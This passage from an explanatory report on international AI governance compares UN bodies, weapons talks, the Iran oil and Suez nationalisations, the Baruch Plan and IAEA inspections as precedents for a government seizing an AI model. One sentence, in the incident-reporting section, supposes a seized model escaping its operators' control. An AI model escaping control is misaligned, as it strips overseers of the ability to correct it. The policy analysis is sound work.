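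Russia was the most stubborn opponent of binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two European diplomats who said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The states that wanted a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

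A treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop a government from seizing a model, but it might limit how the government used it afterwards. Anthropic's contract terms set such a limit, and the US Defense Department punished the company for keeping it. If a treaty had bound the United States to the same limit, nationalising Anthropic would not have removed it.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one in a forum where Russia could not block it. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the governments most likely to build these weapons would probably not join.

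### Codes, reports and regional law

Some arrangements outside the UN move faster because fewer governments have to agree. In 2023 the US government obtained promises from leading American developers to make their systems safer and protect their models from hackers. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council in 2024 that the G7 had then expanded these promises into a code of conduct for developers everywhere. The code recommends testing models for safety risks. Following its security advice could make model weights harder to steal, but the code is written for companies, and little in it applies to a government with a court order.

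Another project, the International AI Safety Report, has a mandate from 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 100 independent experts work on it under Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. It summarises what scientists know about the safety of advanced AI and where they disagree. Like the UN panel, it has no authority over governments.

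European institutions have gone further and made law. The European Union has its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, has a convention on AI. Both contain exemptions for national security and defence, the reasons a government would most likely give for a seizure. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it could bind its members only as far as they agreed in its founding treaty, and it could not bind governments that didn't join.

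The UN bodies, the weapons talks and the G7 code compare as follows:

| Body or text | Legal force | Reach over companies | Reach over national-security use | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly resolutions and Global Digital Compact | Recommendations and political commitments | Indirect, through governments | One resolution discusses military AI | None |
| Scientific panel | None; it reports evidence | Depends on what companies disclose | Excludes military matters | None beyond publicity |
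| Global Dialogue | None; its chairs write a summary | Companies may attend | Excludes military matters | None beyond publicity |
| Security Council | Could bind every state, but apparently has no AI resolution so far | Through orders to governments | Full, if no permanent member objects | Sanctions or force in theory; none used over AI |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | None yet; the promised instrument may or may not bind | Indirect, through governments | Limited to one kind of weapon | None |
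| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | Direct, if a company adopts it | Little, since it addresses developers | None |

### The case for starting with evidence

Defenders of these bodies can accept most of this and still think them worthwhile. A United Nations (2024) white paper on AI governance argues that assessments by independent experts give an issue legitimacy and help states agree on how to respond. The usual precedent is climate change, where the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a treaty in 1992 that later agreements have built on.

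AI is harder to study in this way because the most important facts about a frontier model are on computers owned by a few companies, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. If governments took control of those companies, the panel would need information from the governments whose conduct it was assessing. The white paper suggests learning from the audits and inspections used in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, but warns that AI is more decentralised than any of them.

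Incident reporting may be the more promising place to begin, because even rivals benefit from hearing about an accident that could spread to them. The United States and China have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Nuclear power also offers a precedent. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires them to notify other countries of accidents that could send radiation across a border. But the treaty lets them choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with the same gap would cover a private laboratory's accidents, but might stop covering them if the government took over the laboratory for military use.

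Governments could avoid this by attaching the duty to the model instead of the company, so that whoever controlled the weights, including a government that had seized them, had to report serious incidents. Such a rule would not prevent the seizure, but other states would have a better chance of learning that a seized model had attacked a foreign network or escaped its operators' control. They could also bring the Security Council firmer evidence than suspicion and leaked intelligence.

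The weapons talks are a reason to doubt that evidence will be enough. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, pointed out after the November conference that the talks were in their 14th year. By then diplomats had plenty of information about autonomous weapons, and most of them wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the military powers that expect to use the weapons did not.

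## What did the UN do when Iran nationalised its oil and Egypt the Suez Canal?

The UN reversed neither nationalisation. In 1951 the Security Council debated Iran's takeover of a British oil company, then postponed the matter indefinitely. Two years later, Britain and the United States helped overthrow the Iranian government. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt after it took over the Suez Canal, and the General Assembly told them to leave. All three withdrew, though Britain did so mainly because the United States was withholding money it badly needed.

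### Iran's oil before the Court

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, grew out of a concession that Iran granted to the British investor William Knox D'Arcy in 1901. The concession was to run for 60 years and gave Iran 16 per cent of the annual profits, according to the University of Maryland's *Complaint of Failure by the Iranian Government to Comply with Provisional Measures*. The British government bought a controlling share in the company in 1914. Iran renegotiated the concession in 1933, but many Iranians still thought it unfair, and between March and May 1951 their parliament passed laws nationalising the oil industry. Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign for nationalisation, became prime minister and carried out the laws.

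Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice on 26 May. On 22 June it asked for interim measures, orders that protect both sides' rights until the final judgment. Iran replied that nobody could bring a complaint against its exercise of sovereignty, and sent no one to the hearing.

On 5 July, with two of its twelve judges dissenting, the International Court of Justice issued an order in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1951) that would have kept the company running under its existing managers, as it had before 1 May. Each government would appoint two members of a five-person supervisory board, and the fifth would come from a third country. The board would audit the accounts and put surplus revenue into bank accounts that neither side could use without a court decision or an agreement. The order was a careful attempt to preserve a disputed asset without deciding who owned it, but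 Iran rejected it.

### Britain's complaint to the Security Council

Britain had considered seizing the company's refinery at Abadan by force. On 27 September the cabinet decided against it, largely because the United States was opposed, and the next day Britain complained to the Security Council. Its draft resolution called on Iran to obey the Court's order and let the British staff stay.

The Council voted nine to two to discuss the complaint, with the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia against. Iran had expelled the last British staff by the time the debate resumed on 15 October. The British delegate acknowledged at the UN Security Council's *560th Meeting* (1951) that this had made Britain's first draft resolution out of date. Mossadegh came to New York to argue that oil was a domestic matter and that the danger to peace came from British warships near Abadan.

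The UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1954) records that Britain's final draft resolution no longer told Iran to obey the Court and only urged both sides to resume negotiations and avoid making the dispute worse. Ecuador proposed a still weaker text, which would have advised the parties to negotiate but left open whether the Council had any authority in the matter. On 19 October the Council instead accepted, by eight votes to one with Britain and Yugoslavia abstaining, a French motion to wait until the Court had ruled on its own jurisdiction. The Council had held six meetings and adopted no resolution.

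Some of this caution had a legal basis. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the Council enforce the Court's judgments but does not mention interim orders, and lawyers disagreed about whether such orders were binding. The Court did not rule that they were until 2001, in a case about a German citizen whom Arizona had executed despite such an order.

On 22 July 1952 the Court decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, and the interim measures lapsed. Its British president, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), Iran had accepted the Court's authority only in disputes about treaties it made after ratifying that acceptance. Britain argued that the 1933 concession was such a treaty because the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had helped to negotiate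 it. The judges held that it was a contract between Iran and a company, and gave the British government no rights of its own. The Security Council never returned to Britain's complaint.

### The embargo and the coup

Britain had already turned to other methods. The big oil companies refused to buy or carry Iranian oil, and Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who did. In 1952 the British authorities in Aden detained the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian crude, and a court there awarded the cargo to Anglo-Iranian. Iran kept its oilfields but had almost no customers, and its production fell by more than 90%. Buyers managed without Iranian oil because Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq were pumping more.

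The World Bank, a UN specialised agency that lends to governments, tried to arrange a compromise. In the winter of 1951–52 it offered to run Iran's oil industry temporarily as a neutral manager. The talks failed over the price of the oil, the return of British technicians and whether the Bank would be acting on Iran's behalf.

American and British intelligence services helped to organise the coup that removed Mossadegh on 19 August 1953. The new government signed a settlement in 1954 with a consortium of foreign companies. Anglo-Iranian received 40 per cent of the consortium, American companies another 40 per cent, and Shell and a French company the rest. Iran kept formal ownership of the oil and half the profits, and paid £25 million in compensation. In practice, foreign companies were running the industry again, so the coup had reversed much of the nationalisation. The UN took no action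 against the coup.

### Egypt takes over the canal

On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, a week after the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for a dam on the Nile. The company was legally Egyptian, but its shareholders were mostly French, and the British government owned a large stake. Nasser promised to pay shareholders the latest market price for their shares and to respect the Convention of Constantinople, an 1888 treaty that keeps the canal open to the ships of all nations.

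Britain and France prepared for war while they negotiated. They also expected the canal to be difficult to run without its European pilots, most of whom walked out in September. Egypt recruited replacements and kept the ships moving, which weakened the argument that only the old company could run the canal.

After private talks between the three foreign ministers and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, the Council voted on a resolution in two parts on 13 October. It unanimously adopted the first part as Resolution 118, which set out six principles for a settlement. These included free passage without discrimination, respect for Egypt's sovereignty, and keeping the canal's operation separate from the politics of any country, but they did not include giving the canal back.

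The second part came closer to that. Eighteen countries that used the canal had proposed an international board to run it. The draft (UN Security Council, 1956) invited Egypt to suggest a system with guarantees at least as effective, and recommended that it cooperate meanwhile with an association of canal users. Nine members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Even if it had passed, it would have been only a recommendation, which Egypt could refuse.

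The Council's record on the canal gave Egypt little reason to worry. In September 1951 the Council had called on Egypt to stop blocking cargo bound for Israel, but Egypt kept blocking it. Israeli ships could not use the canal freely until the 1970s.

### The invasion and the votes

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. The next day, Britain and France demanded that both sides pull back from the canal and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy three towns along it. They gave twelve hours for an answer. Egypt refused, and British and French aircraft began bombing on 31 October.

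The UN moved much faster than it had over Iran:

| Date in 1956 | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 October | Security Council | Six principles for the canal (Resolution 118) | 11–0–0 | Adopted |
| 13 October | Security Council | Guarantees to match the eighteen-country plan | 9–2–0 | Soviet veto |
| 30 October | Security Council | US draft on Israel's withdrawal, with a halt to aid for Israel until it complied | 7–2–2 | British and French vetoes |
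| 30 October | Security Council | Soviet draft for a ceasefire and Israel's withdrawal | 7–2–2 | British and French vetoes |
| 31 October | Security Council | Emergency session of the General Assembly (Resolution 119) | 7–2–2 | Adopted |
| 2 November | General Assembly | Ceasefire and withdrawal of forces | 64–5–6 | Adopted |
| 7 November | General Assembly | Terms for a peacekeeping force | 64–0–12 | Adopted |

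Britain and France also voted against *Security Council resolution 119 (1956)*, which called an emergency session of the General Assembly. They could not veto it because the decision was procedural, so the Assembly met on 1 November under Uniting for Peace and called for a ceasefire within a day.

Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, then proposed an international force to supervise the ceasefire. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had told Parliament he would gladly let the UN take over keeping the peace, so Pearson's proposal gave him a way to withdraw without openly admitting defeat. The first soldiers of the United Nations Emergency Force reached Egypt on 15 November. The UN had sent unarmed observers to conflicts before, but this was its first armed peacekeeping force.

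The force had no authority to fight its way in or to run the canal. It could stay only with Egypt's consent, and when Egypt withdrew that consent in May 1967, the soldiers began to leave. Egypt and Israel were at war again within three weeks.

### The run on the pound

By the time Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, it was also losing dollars quickly. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century*, explains that the Bank of England was spending its reserves to hold the pound at $2.80. The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion because it assumed markets would take anything less as a sign that Britain might have to devalue. The reserves had been falling slowly before the invasion, but then speculators began selling far more pounds.

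Only the United States could arrange help on the scale Britain needed, either directly or through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. The American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, said support would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Harold Macmillan, who ran the British Treasury, had thought a ceasefire would be enough, but the Americans wanted the troops out.

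On 24 November the Assembly repeated its demand for withdrawal, and the troops stayed. But Macmillan would have to announce on 4 December that British reserves had fallen below $2 billion, and on 3 December Britain promised to complete its withdrawal within weeks. The same day, Humphrey stopped resisting a large rescue and proposed a package of $1.3 billion, of which Britain would draw $561 million immediately. The IMF's board approved it, with only Egypt abstaining.

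The timing strongly suggests that money did more than the Assembly's votes to get the troops out. The IMF is a UN specialised agency, but Boughton's account leaves little doubt that the American decision was decisive. Israel held out longer, until March 1957, and left after President Eisenhower had publicly backed pressure on it.

The UN still made a difference. The Assembly's resolution gave the United States a specific demand, endorsed by 64 states, to set as a condition of its financial help. The peacekeepers made it easier for Britain and France to withdraw. Without them, the Americans might have had to accept a slower withdrawal or negotiate its terms themselves.

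Events in Hungary at the same time show how little the Assembly could do alone. Soviet troops began crushing an uprising there on 4 November. After the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which demanded that the troops withdraw. But the Soviet Union did not depend on American loans, and Eisenhower would not risk nuclear war, so Soviet troops stayed until 1991.

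In 1956 the UN helped to restrain the states that attacked Egypt after it nationalised the canal. This happened because the United States, the UN's most powerful member, sided with Egypt, partly out of anger at its allies' secrecy and fear of losing Arab support to Moscow. In Iran the United States discouraged an open invasion in 1951, then helped to organise a coup in 1953. The UN did not protect Mossadegh from either the embargo or the coup.

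### Paying for the canal

Egypt had blocked the canal by sinking ships in it. A UN salvage fleet cleared them, and a notice from the United Nations (1958) named the banks that would collect a surcharge from shipowners to repay the cost. Traffic resumed under Egyptian management in April 1957. That month Egypt filed a declaration with the UN reaffirming the 1888 treaty, and it later accepted the International Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty. These commitments promised users access to the canal but gave them no part in running it.

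The shareholders' representatives and Egypt agreed the main terms of compensation in Rome on 29 April 1958. The New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Suez Canal Shares* (1958) that the World Bank, whose mediation in Iran had failed, helped to broker the terms, and that the final talks were also to take place under its auspices. Egypt agreed to pay 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, then about $81 million, and left the shareholders all the company's assets abroad, according to the text in *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The company's concession had been due to expire in 1968.

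Egypt responded to the invasion by taking over many British businesses that had nothing to do with the canal. Under an agreement that the British government announced to Parliament (Hansard, 1959), Egypt paid £27.5 million for property it had nationalised and released what it was still holding.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

A canal cannot be moved and oil is hard to sell in secret, but a model's weights can be copied. The court in Aden could award the *Rose Mary*'s cargo to Anglo-Iranian because the tanker had sailed into a British port, whereas no court could recover every copy of the weights. A board like the one the International Court designed for Anglo-Iranian would also come too late, because the judges took 13 days to act on Britain's request and a government could copy the weights in the first few hours.

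But copying also means the developer loses less. Anglo-Iranian could not pump Iranian oil from London, whereas an American company whose foreign data centre had been seized would still have its model at home. It would lose the building, the chips and the secrecy of the weights. A settlement like the one over Suez could pay for the building and chips, but it could not make the weights secret again.

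Compute is more like oil. Data centres are large, fixed and dependent on foreign suppliers, so an embargo could hurt a government that seized one. The embargo on Iran cut off the state's main export within months, but a seized data centre could run for years without new chips while its model fell further behind. The researchers would probably be harder to replace than the canal's pilots, whose job was demanding but well understood.

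Delay would also help a government that seized an AI system more than it helped Iran or Egypt. The owners waited nearly two years for terms over Suez and more than three over Iran's oil. In jhallard's scenario, a seized model is no longer among the best after three months. By the time the two sides settled, the model might be worth little, and the government would have had use of it when it was most valuable.

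In 1956 the Security Council could hold Egypt to an existing promise, in the 1888 treaty, that ships of all nations could pass. Access to AI models has no equivalent, so foreign customers who lost a frontier model could point to their contracts, but few governments could point to a treaty. Under the Iranian judgment, a company's contract with a host state does not become a treaty merely because diplomats helped to negotiate it. This matters to developers that build data centres abroad, because American officials have helped to arrange some of these deals, notably in the Gulf. If the host state then seized the data centre, the United States would need some other agreement to bring the case before the Court.

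The balance of power has changed even more than the kind of asset. Iran and Egypt were poor countries without vetoes, and the governments complaining about them included two permanent members of the Security Council, yet those governments could not get a binding order. If the United States or China took over an AI developer today, it could veto any order against itself. The owners would also mostly be its own citizens, so other governments would have less to complain about than Britain did in 1951.

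No country has the hold over the United States or China that the United States had over Britain in 1956. Britain needed dollars within days, and one American official could refuse them. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but it depends on American military support and could hardly cut off the United States. China has already spent years adapting to American restrictions on chips. A large group of countries might put serious pressure on either government by acting together, but they would first have to agree, and then keep to the agreement for much longer than the month it took to get Britain to back down.

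The precedents fit best if a smaller state seizes an American company's data centre on its own soil. That state might well keep the building and pay for it years later, as Egypt did with the canal. The United States would be in Britain's position, but without a stronger ally to stop it from using force. It might prefer to act covertly, as it did in the Iranian coup, and break into the data centre's systems to erase the weights. The UN did nothing about that coup, and it would have even less evidence to act on if only a few servers had been wiped.

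## Why did the plan to put atomic energy under the United Nations fail?

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international authority under the UN. The plan failed mainly because the Soviet Union was determined to have its own bomb and the United States would not give up its bombs until the new system was working. The plan was governments' most serious attempt to have an international body own a strategic technology in their place. Its American designers also thought hard about what would happen if a government seized the authority's property.

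### The commission of January 1946

The General Assembly's first resolution dealt with the atomic bomb. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the Assembly voted 47 to none, with four members not voting, to set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946). The commission was to propose ways to share basic science, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect complying states from those that cheated.

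The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission consisted of the members of the Security Council plus Canada and took its directions from the Council, according to *Atomic Energy Commission*, a summary of the commission's founding. A majority of the commission could recommend a plan, but the Council had to approve it, and the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto there.

### Why the Americans wanted an international owner

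The US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the State Department, to prepare its position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large government power company, led the five consultants who did most of the work. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The group's findings, published in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

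The consultants began by looking for a workable inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's operators intended. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Few good scientists would want such a job, and those who took it would soon know less than the people they were checking. Governments would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

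The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions. If a government opened its own uranium mine, for example, the mine would be illegal whatever its stated purpose.

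### A year's warning

The authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country could seize them. The consultants designed much of the system around this danger. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that a UN guard could be little more than a token against the host state's army, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among the main powers. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have similar ones on theirs. The authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where it could, in forms unsuitable for bombs.

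Under these conditions, the consultants expected a seizure to be obvious at once. They estimated that the government responsible would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. In that time other states could act together against it, or take over the plants on their own soil and arm themselves. The consultants wanted to make sure that a government gained no lead from a seizure, which they did not expect the UN to prevent.

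The warning time was less secure than it looked because it relied partly on "denaturing", mixing bomb material with something to make it unusable in a weapon. People publicly doubted this within days, and on 9 April the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that leading atomic scientists had met to assess how much safety it offered. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the episode can teach about AI, write that denaturing is not technically possible. This is too strong a claim for uranium, which a government would have to enrich again after dilution, but denatured plutonium can still be used to make a bomb.

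Spreading the plants also had a drawback. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months with a seized plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would have brought every host country closer to a bomb, though it would also have made any seizure public. That trade-off would have been worthwhile only if other governments could be relied on to act within the year.

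### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants, and his speech to the commission on 14 June put much more emphasis on punishment than they had. The speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violations, which included seizing any plant that the authority owned or licensed. Baruch argued that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalty, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate".

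The order of events mattered as much as the penalties. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, which gave the United States a hidden veto because it could learn where the uranium was and then abandon the plan. The consultants had also put control of uranium first, and had left the United States free to keep making bombs in the early stages. Baruch was more explicit that the United States would stop only when the whole control system, including the punishments, was in effective operation. He left the timetable to a charter that had not yet been written. Under either version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory before the United States gave up any bombs.

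### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Governments would punish violators under their own laws, a committee would work out how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay.

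In July, Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. He told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In the autumn, the commission's scientists reported that they saw no technical reason why effective control would be impossible, but they did not consider whether governments would accept it.

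The Soviet position then shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, recounts that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. This conceded the principle of inspection, but the Soviet Union could have used its veto to limit what the inspectors did.

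At the end of December the commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report said that a ban on atomic weapons should be part of a comprehensive control treaty, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but Gromyko still wanted the ban to come first.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the nearly three years of fruitless talks that followed. The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. In May 1948 the commission reported a deadlock, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution that would have approved the commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not make anyone carry it out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb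 in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

### Testing the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that the Soviet Union was determined to have a bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and the negotiations do not seem to have slowed it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. The recollection is late and was published by his son, but it fits what Stalin did. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either.

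The Americans had reasons to keep their atomic bombs. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home, and officials relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Some officials also expected the American lead to last, which gave them little reason to bargain it away. Wu reports that two senior science advisers expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to take about twenty.

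Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the offer was one-sided. He argued that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the deal.

Baruch's veto clause probably did less damage than the attention it received would suggest. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, and it gave Gromyko an easy objection. Acheson and other critics argued that the clause hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war however the Council voted. They overstated the point slightly, since a veto could still block sanctions short of war. But dropping the clause would not have won Gromyko over, because he also opposed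 the authority's ownership of the plants and wanted the United States to disarm first.

Mistrust over inspection was a deeper problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Soviet leaders depended on foreigners not knowing how weak the country was after the war, and a survey of its mines and factories would also have helped American bombers find them. The consultants thought that international ownership would make inspection easier, but it would also have put foreign managers permanently inside Stalin's most sensitive industry.

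The American and Soviet governments very probably could not have agreed on any version of the plan. An immediate ban might have suited Stalin, but Washington would have rejected it. Before the Senate confirmed Baruch, he had to promise in writing to disclose nothing without safeguards and agree to nothing without Congress's consent. That summer Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner in building the bomb. Stalin would still have had reason to reject a version that restored the veto, because it would have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines.

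A smaller agreement, perhaps on sharing basic science, might have been possible, but it would not have stopped either country from building bombs. Governments eventually settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects plants that states continue to own. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may also be far more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly.

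### Uranium and chips

The consultants' plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from something as common as clay or iron. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. In one way chips would be easier to control than uranium, because nearly all the leading ones come from Taiwan, while uranium lies underground in many countries.

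Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an international authority could have bought up the supply without disturbing many businesses. AI chips run services that companies and the public use every day, and an authority that took them over would own a large part of the technology industry. Controlling chips would also do less to restrict AI models that already exist. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but copying a model's weights takes no new chips. An authority that withheld chips could only slow the training of new models and limit how many copies a government could run at once.

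The consultants could also roughly distinguish dangerous plants from safe ones. That distinction would be much harder to make in AI, where civilian and military users can share a model.

### How much warning an AI seizure would give

A government that seized a plutonium plant would have needed about a year to become a serious threat, but one that seized a frontier model and the data centre running it could use the model the same day. Other states might have some warning before the government trained a better model, since that would take months and perhaps new chips. But they would have no time to prepare for what the seized model could already do, such as breaking into computer networks.

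Other states might also fail to notice the seizure. Soldiers at a reactor are easy to see, but a government can gain control of an AI developer through a confidential agreement or a secret order. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a government running a dangerous plant would have clearly been breaking the rules, because only the international authority was allowed to run one. Today companies and governments both run powerful models legally, so other states would have to find out who was actually making the decisions.

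Spreading the technology among several countries might work better. If the main powers all held the same model, a government that took sole control of its copy would gain no technical lead. But thieves would have more places to steal the model from, and every host government could misuse its copy immediately. The atomic plan was safer in this respect because a government that seized a plant would still have needed a long time to build a stockpile of bombs.

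### Who would have to give up a lead

In 1946 one government had all the atomic bombs and owned the plants that made them, so it could at least offer to hand them over. Today private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among several reasons why atomic energy is a poor guide to AI. They add that AI is already very valuable commercially, that its use is harder to verify, and that people in 1946 had just seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. Most of these differences would probably make it even harder to put AI under international ownership.

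Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, whereas there is no obvious level at which a better AI model stops being useful. The leading country may therefore never feel that it has enough of an advantage to stop. However, they note that today's great powers know much more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests conflict less directly.

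The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes the failure as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. It describes the power they would give up as largely symbolic, but in 1946 the United States would have lost the weapon it relied on to deter the Soviet army, and the Soviet Union would have lost control of its uranium. The United States and China would have to give up something just as practical to an international owner of AI. China, which has far less computing power, would have good reason to repeat Gromyko's demand that the leader give up its advantage first. The United States would probably want inspections in China before it gave up anything, as Baruch wanted them in the Soviet Union. But Truman's government was at least willing to propose international control, and Trump has rejected it.

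## What have weapons inspectors achieved against unwilling states?

Weapons inspectors have a good record with governments that had already decided to do without a weapon, but a poor one with governments that badly wanted one. For decades they have checked that most countries keep their nuclear material out of bombs, and they verified the destruction of all the chemical weapon stockpiles that governments declared. But Iraq hid a nuclear programme from them until it lost a war, and North Korea expelled them and tested a bomb. Iran has kept them out of its most important nuclear sites since June 2025.

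After the Baruch Plan failed, governments kept their own nuclear plants, and most eventually let outsiders check them. Governments later accepted broader inspections for chemical weapons, but they never agreed on inspections for biological weapons.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 |
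| What inspectors check | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Weapon stockpiles, former weapons plants and parts of the chemical industry | Nothing, because there are no inspectors |
| What can follow a breach | The inspectorate's board reports the state to the Security Council | Members can suspend the state's rights and take grave cases to the UN | Another state can complain to the Security Council |
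| Who is exempt | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Nobody | Nobody |

### Counting uranium

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 members. All but five promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to place all their peaceful nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) calls this trade the grand bargain at the heart of the agency and suggests it as a possible model for AI.

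A government first declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant. Inspectors then check each plant's books against the government's reports and confirm that the material is there by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory in Austria. The IAEA compares this process to auditing a bank. Cameras and seals show whether anybody has moved anything between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal uranium or plutonium that the government didn't declare. The agency has more than 275 inspectors for over 1,300 sites.

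Nuclear inspectors visit most often where a government could make a bomb fastest. IAEA training slides give a goal of detecting missing material within one month if it could go almost straight into a weapon, three months if such material is still inside spent fuel, and twelve months if it needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes rules that usually require inspectors to announce a visit 24 hours ahead at the most sensitive plants and a week ahead elsewhere.

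Auditing uranium works because uranium cannot be copied. If ten kilograms are missing from a store, the records will not balance until someone accounts for them. A similar audit could not reveal extra copies of a model's weights, and a day's notice of an inspection would be more than enough time to make one.

### The five exemptions

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five states that qualify are the permanent members of the Security Council, and the treaty does not require them to accept any inspections. All five have voluntarily agreed to offer the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and it inspects some of them. They can generally take material off the list.

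An AI treaty that followed the same pattern would exempt the countries that were ahead in AI when it was signed. The United States and China could then take over their own laboratories without admitting inspectors, but Brazil and Indonesia would have to admit them.

In the states it does cover, the nuclear system makes the government responsible for safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material under its control, whether a company or a ministry owns the reactor. A government that nationalised a power station would not breach the NPT, but it could not use the takeover to get rid of the inspectors. A similar rule would suit AI well. But a government may remove nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a government exempt a seized model by assigning it to the armed forces.

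### Iraq before and after 1991

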